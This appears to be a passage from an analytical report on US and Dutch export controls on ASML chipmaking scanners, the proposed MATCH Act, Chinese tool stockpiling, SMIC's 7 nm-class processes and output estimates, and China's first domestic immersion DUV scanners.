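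By October 2024 the 0% rule no longer applies to machines from the Netherlands, and the Dutch government decides both applications. The Dutch have no formal equivalent of the American fab test, so the result for SMIC South depends on how officials judge the case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over foreign-built tools that December, but it exempted the Netherlands, so the Dutch government still decides these applications.

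SMIC might also move the second scanner to its advanced fab, SMIC South, after delivery. BIS wrote that it kept jurisdiction over later transfers of a machine that came from a country without an equivalent control. If ASML shipped the scanner in December 2023, before the Dutch control existed, moving it to SMIC South would therefore appear to need an American licence, though BIS could enforce that requirement only if it learned of the move.

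### Why other Chinese fabs could keep buying

Fabs also need immersion scanners to make 28 nm chips, because the tightest wires on these chips typically have a pitch of about 90 nm. A scanner working in air cannot print a pitch below 96.5 nm in one exposure, even in theory. A ban on all immersion scanners would therefore have restricted 28 nm production, which BIS did not intend.

Diplomacy also limited how widely the United States could apply the 0% rule. Members of the Dutch parliament complained about it even though it affected only a few fabs, and extending it to every Chinese buyer would have put far more of ASML's business under American control. Companies had already warned BIS that unilateral rules encourage foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. A zero threshold makes that harder, since a single controlled part brings the machine under the EAR, but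 it also gives ASML a reason to remove every such part.

One argument for closing the gap is that the 1980i is the same scanner whether it is in a 28 nm fab or a 7 nm fab. Wccftech found that ASML's product brief promoted it for multiple patterning and as "a cost-effective solution for advanced nodes". A licence can restrict where SMIC installs the scanner, but SMIC's compliance is difficult to check. Each sale to an older fab also adds to the stock of machines in China that could later make advanced chips.

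Those concerns are stronger for SMIC than for Chinese chipmakers in general. SMIC runs advanced and older fabs, sometimes close together, and its engineers already know how to make 7 nm chips with immersion scanners. A company that has never made anything below 28 nm would need much more than the scanner to make 7 nm chips. But if a ban applied only to SMIC, it could still seek machines through other Chinese buyers. Two firms on the Entity List allegedly acted as buyers of American equipment for SMIC.

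### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), a bill before the US Congress, would restrict immersion scanners across China. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. If they did not, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' machines, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

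Accounts of the bill differ on how much it would restrict. In October 2026, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described a ban on ASML selling or servicing chip machines in China. In late November, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) described narrower restrictions, on immersion scanners and on support for equipment already in China. On 5 December, 葉's Taiwanese report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) described tougher licensing for DUV machines and limits on their maintenance. Negotiators were still working on the text in late November, so these accounts may describe different drafts, but all of them include servicing.

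Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to add the Senate version, S.4281, to the annual defence authorisation act, so that it would not have to pass separately, and to hold a final vote before the year-end recess. The White House's position was less clear. A senior European official told reporters that when the EU raised its concerns, the White House said only that the bill was Congress's initiative.

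The servicing provision could affect SMIC sooner than a sales ban, because a sales ban would still let SMIC use the scanners it already had. If McGuire is right that Chinese fabs probably could not keep ASML's machines running without ASML, losing service would also do SMIC more damage. It would affect 28 nm production too, because the older fabs depend on the same kind of service.

Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort, argues that keeping advanced chipmaking equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its chip industry. ASML replies that a cut-off would eventually do the opposite by speeding up China's development of its own machines. Chinese fabs that can buy ASML's scanners and call on its engineers have less reason to accept an inferior domestic machine or spend years learning to make replacement parts. Without that support, they would have to take the installed scanners apart,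 work out how to repair them and, in time, try to copy them.

ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, and China was already pursuing self-sufficiency. BIS noted in 2023 that China's five-year plan called for "secure and controllable" domestic supply chains. China therefore has an incentive to copy ASML's machines even without the MATCH Act, though the bill could strengthen it. Whether that matters depends on how long Chinese engineers would need to learn to maintain the scanners by themselves. If it took many years, the United States would gain a long period of reduced Chinese output, but if it took only one or two, it would have given up a lasting source of influence for a short interruption.

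The cost to ASML could be large. China accounts for about 20% of its sales, and IO+ estimated that up to $9 billion was at risk. According to 葉, JPMorgan estimated that ASML's expected 2028 revenue would fall by 10%, which implies that the company would keep about half of its Chinese business if China's share of sales stays near its present level.

European officials object mainly to the way the United States would impose the controls. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. The Dutch government considers the bill an unacceptable extension of American law. Dutch members of parliament have backed the government, and some have called for protection at the European level.

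The 0% de minimis rule had applied similar pressure. It subjected ASML's older scanners to American licensing until the Netherlands adopted its own control, then lapsed. But that rule let the Dutch government decide on sales to 28 nm fabs, and ASML expected to lose no revenue from the change. The MATCH Act would set a deadline and require allies to restrict trade they have so far chosen to allow.

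A ban on servicing could also make SMIC's fabs harder to monitor. BIS has cited toolmakers' on-site staff as one safeguard against misuse of equipment, and ASML would have little reason to keep engineers in a fab whose machines they could not repair.

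## Buying tools before the deadlines, and what SMIC made with them

Chinese chipmakers could see most of these restrictions coming and bought tools before they took effect. Japan's control on immersion scanners came nine and a half months after the American rules of 7 October 2022, and ASML could ship some of the models that the Netherlands restricted until the end of 2023. A fab that began ordering when BIS first acted therefore had almost fifteen months to take delivery of those models.

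Early in that period, some of China's largest chipmakers scrambled for equipment, spare parts and materials, according to Che's *Chinese chip firms stockpile equipment ahead of US-Japan-Netherlands agreement*. Japanese suppliers kept filling orders while they waited for details of the new rules. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern in which Japan and the Netherlands often match an American control six months late, or never, and Chinese companies rush-order years' worth of tools in the meantime. KrASIA had earlier reported that SMIC was stockpiling equipment against American restrictions, when it had only recently begun small-scale production of 14 nm chips.

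In a later case, BIS announced limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, more than half of the 11.4 million it ever supplied directly.

The deadlines explain less of China's buying of the NXT:1980i, the scanner it bought most, because fabs outside advanced logic could order it without a licence until September 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newly banned 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. Buyers may have feared a wider ban, but the Dutch government announced its own licence requirement only a day before it took effect.

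### China's purchases and SMIC's share

Chinese buyers spent $38 billion at the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of the five companies' revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. The committee also obtained China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold, counted in units:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
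| Dry (without the water film) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

McGuire told Congress that the 70% represents about 90 immersion scanners, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. China accounted for only 36% of ASML's 2024 sales by revenue, because the EUV machines that China cannot buy cost far more.

These totals cover all of China, and SMIC accounts for a limited part of them. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million to Chinese companies that were on a US restriction list at the time of sale. Tokyo Electron sold these companies $1.23 billion, and ASML sold them $2.98 billion. SMIC was one of several companies in that group, so its purchases from the five toolmakers cannot have exceeded about $5 billion, or 13% of the Chinese total, unless the committee missed some of SMIC's affiliates or SMIC bought through other firms.

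The same figures show that American sales to the restricted companies fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while combined sales to them by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. All five toolmakers counted SMIC's Beijing company among their top 30 customers in China over those three years. Four of them also listed other SMIC companies, including SMIC South.

It is harder to say how much of this buying was stockpiling. A company building a 28 nm fab needs immersion scanners whether or not it fears a ban. According to McGuire, almost 60% of the world's fabs for 28 nm and older chips that started production between 2023 and 2025 were in China. Imports also rose 4% in 2025 to a record $51.1 billion, by the customs figures in Silverado (2026), which cover more suppliers than the committee's total. They should have fallen if Chinese companies had merely brought forward later purchases.

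Lithography sales give some support to the stockpiling explanation. China's share of ASML's sales fell from about 33% in 2025 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). The Straits Times (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, gives a share of roughly 16% for the first half of 2026. Chinese fabs that had bought ahead would order less, but China's share would also fall if ASML sold more elsewhere.

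In September 2026 a claim circulated that CXMT and YMTC, China's leading memory makers, already held enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. TransMedia's *CXMT e YMTC ya cuentan con máquinas EUV basadas en ASML* (2026) attributes the claim to the Financial Times. The claim includes no figure for SMIC. TransMedia's headline calls the machines EUV scanners, but the article describes DUV machines.

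### From the Mate 60 to the Kirin 9030

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor that SMIC made on its N+2 process. Unlike the bitcoin-mining chip of 2022, this was a complex product for a mass market. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) judged that N+2 was dense enough to count as a true 7 nm process, similar to the one TSMC introduced in 2018. On that basis, MERICS, a German institute that studies China, put SMIC roughly five years behind TSMC.

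Huawei used N+2 for two more generations of phone chips. N+2's successor, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030 Pro. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) calls that chip the most advanced made in China at its launch.

SemiAnalysis took that chip apart and published the results in June 2026 in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). It compared the chip with the Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. It cut thin slices through the Kirin's logic and memory in two perpendicular directions and measured the structures under an electron microscope. To estimate density, it used a standard mix of two common circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a storage element at 40%.

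| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest metal wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Million transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC's N+3 is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6. The two have the same gate pitch, so the whole advantage comes from N+3's shorter cell (240 ÷ 228 = 1.05). SMIC reduced the height partly by placing the contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do on N6. N+3's gate pitch and cell height are each 9.5% smaller than N+2's, so a cell of the same design takes up about 18% less area.

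To reach this density, SMIC had to use quadruple patterning for its lowest wires, which have a pitch of 32.5 nm. Double patterning is enough for the wires on N6. SMIC's wires are tighter than the 36 nm ones in Intel's latest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison cherry-picked, because tighter wires in one layer do not make the whole process better. They took only a handful of slices, so the smallest dimensions are approximate, and density does not measure how many chips work.

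The Kirin 9030 Pro performs like an Android flagship phone chip from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, so the gap overstates SMIC's own lag.

In 2023 Patel and colleagues forecast that N+3 would be a "5nm" process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and that SMIC would make a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026. N+3 arrived on time, but the teardown found a density well below that. Ahmad, who worked on both analyses, and Wagner now estimate that another generation could reach 137.8 million, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, but that it would cost more and leave less margin for error than the step to N+3 did.

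### Capacity and yield

SMIC does not publish its capacity at 7 nm. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. The 2025 figure equals about 101,000 of the older 8-inch wafers, roughly a tenth of SMIC's total capacity.

An earlier calculation shows how many scanners such output needs. In 2023 SemiAnalysis heard that SMIC had well over 30 advanced immersion scanners from ASML across all its nodes, and that 15 would be in its first 7 nm fab by mid-2024. It assumed that each wafer needs 60 passes through a scanner, and that each scanner manages 165 passes an hour, half of ASML's advertised rate:

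15 scanners × 165 passes an hour × 720 hours a month ÷ 60 passes per wafer = 29,700 wafers a month

One scanner therefore supports about 1,980 wafers a month if it never stops, so 45,000 wafers a month would need 23 scanners. China bought about 90 scanners in 2024. N+3 needs more passes and scanners need maintenance, but even at half this productivity the 2024 purchases would cover the estimated capacity for 2026. Most of the machines presumably went to older logic or to memory, but they are still a large reserve if SMIC can move some into its advanced fabs.

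Patel and colleagues alleged, without offering documents, that SMIC was already doing this with other equipment by telling suppliers that tools were for 28 nm production and then using them at 7 nm. Other fabs may also add to China's advanced output, since Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction.

Estimates of yield are less certain still. In 2023 SemiAnalysis heard of a defect density at SMIC of about 0.14, normally counted per square centimetre, which was roughly twice TSMC's on comparable processes. In the simplest model, which spreads defects at random, the share of chips without one is:

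yield = e^(−area × defect density)

A phone chip of 1.4 square centimetres, the size of the Kirin 9030, would then have a yield of 82%, and a large AI chip of 6 square centimetres would have a yield of 43%. The 82% yield for phone chips conflicts with the 50% that CSIS's sources gave for the same year. SemiAnalysis supported its figure with photographs of clean-looking transistors and the small variation in performance between phones, but admitted that neither was conclusive. By 2025 it was describing SMIC's 7 nm yields as poor, partly because large AI chips are hard to make.

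### How many AI chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main AI chips that SMIC makes, and estimates of their output in 2025 differ by a factor of four:

| Source of the estimate | Chips in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US government | No more than 200,000 | Ascend chips that Huawei makes within China |
| Press reports | 250,000 | Output expressed as Ascend 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | All Ascend chips shipped, including those with TSMC silicon |

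The estimates differ partly because they include different chips. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues count finished chips that use those dies, while the American figure appears to leave them out.

Estimates of SMIC's output still differ. Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far above the American upper estimate, but thought many would go unused for lack of HBM. They forecast that once Huawei ran out of foreign memory, Chinese suppliers could provide enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026, compared with more than 5 million if memory were not a constraint. If they are right, memory controls limited Huawei's AI chip production more than the controls on SMIC's tools did.

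### The dispute over whether the controls worked

SemiAnalysis subtitled its September 2023 report "US Sanctions Have Failed". It was judging SMIC against the US government's aim of stopping China from making advanced chips. By that standard, the Kirin 9000S was a policy failure, though SMIC had already reached 7 nm before the October 2022 rules.

McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that the controls were "working—but not well enough". He said China's chipmakers had gone from two generations behind TSMC, Samsung and Intel in 2019 to three in 2025, as those companies kept advancing while SMIC stayed at 7 nm. At the node where China could make as many chips as it wanted, it was five generations behind. The teardown of N+3 supports him on the technology gap, since it puts SMIC's newest process on par with a TSMC process that is several generations old.

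Comparing SMIC with foreign leaders cannot show how much of the gap the controls caused, because SMIC might have fallen behind anyway, as other chipmakers have. The strongest evidence that controls had an effect is SMIC's lack of EUV, which forces it to use the extra patterning that Ahmad and Wagner measured. But the EUV block dates from 2019, so it is not evidence that the 2022 and 2023 rules had an effect.

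The House Select Committee found "limited expansion" in China's revenue and capacity at advanced logic nodes, mainly at SMIC, since the 2020 listing and the 2022 controls. It contrasted this with China's rising share of the market for older chips, where the rules left most tools unrestricted. The committee gave no capacity figures for SMIC, and its finding fits poorly with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 wafers a month. SMIC claimed only 15,000 for its 14 nm fab at the end of 2020. If both numbers are right, SMIC's advanced capacity at least tripled in five years. That expansion is limited only compared with TSMC's capacity or with what SMIC might have built with free access to tools.

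SemiAnalysis has moved towards McGuire's position. By September 2025 it judged that export controls had been effective in limiting Chinese chip production, mainly because of memory. Ahmad and Wagner wrote in 2026 that China was still advancing but was not closing the gap with the leaders. According to Electronics360, the research firm TrendForce also thinks the equipment controls have significantly constrained China's advanced capacity.

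Demand for SMIC's chips has not suffered. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company had its first $3 billion quarter in the second quarter of 2026 and ran its fabs at 93.7% of capacity. Those results cover every node. American limits on foreign AI chips help demand by leaving Chinese customers with fewer alternatives.

### Chinese-made immersion scanners

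All of these estimates assume that SMIC depends on foreign scanners. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive some in the first year. A day later, Potkin (2026) of Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. It had absorbed teams from the state scanner maker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier.

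"Mass production" overstates Aishengna's output so far. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had delivered its first five machines. ASML, by comparison, expected to ship about 130 immersion systems in 2026, according to *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware explained that the chipmakers will use the first machines to test whether they work on a production line rather than to make chips in volume.

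Potkin's source said the scanner needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. Neither report gave the scanner's overlay or speed, the two figures that would show whether it could make 7 nm chips at a tolerable yield and cost.

Only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had predicted that China would produce immersion scanners at commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That article presents the July news as embarrassing for the forecast. Five test machines do not refute a prediction about commercial scale, but 20 working machines in 2027 would count against it. At the productivity SemiAnalysis assumed for ASML's scanners, 20 machines could support almost 40,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. At a quarter of that productivity, they would support about 10,000, which would still be useful to SMIC if it lost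 access to ASML's machines or service.

Huawei is central to the effort. It finances lithography suppliers and helps connect them with SMIC, according to *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026). But the project's flagship machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unless Chinese suppliers can make lenses of similar quality, Aishengna's output will depend on how many Zeiss lenses it can obtain indirectly.
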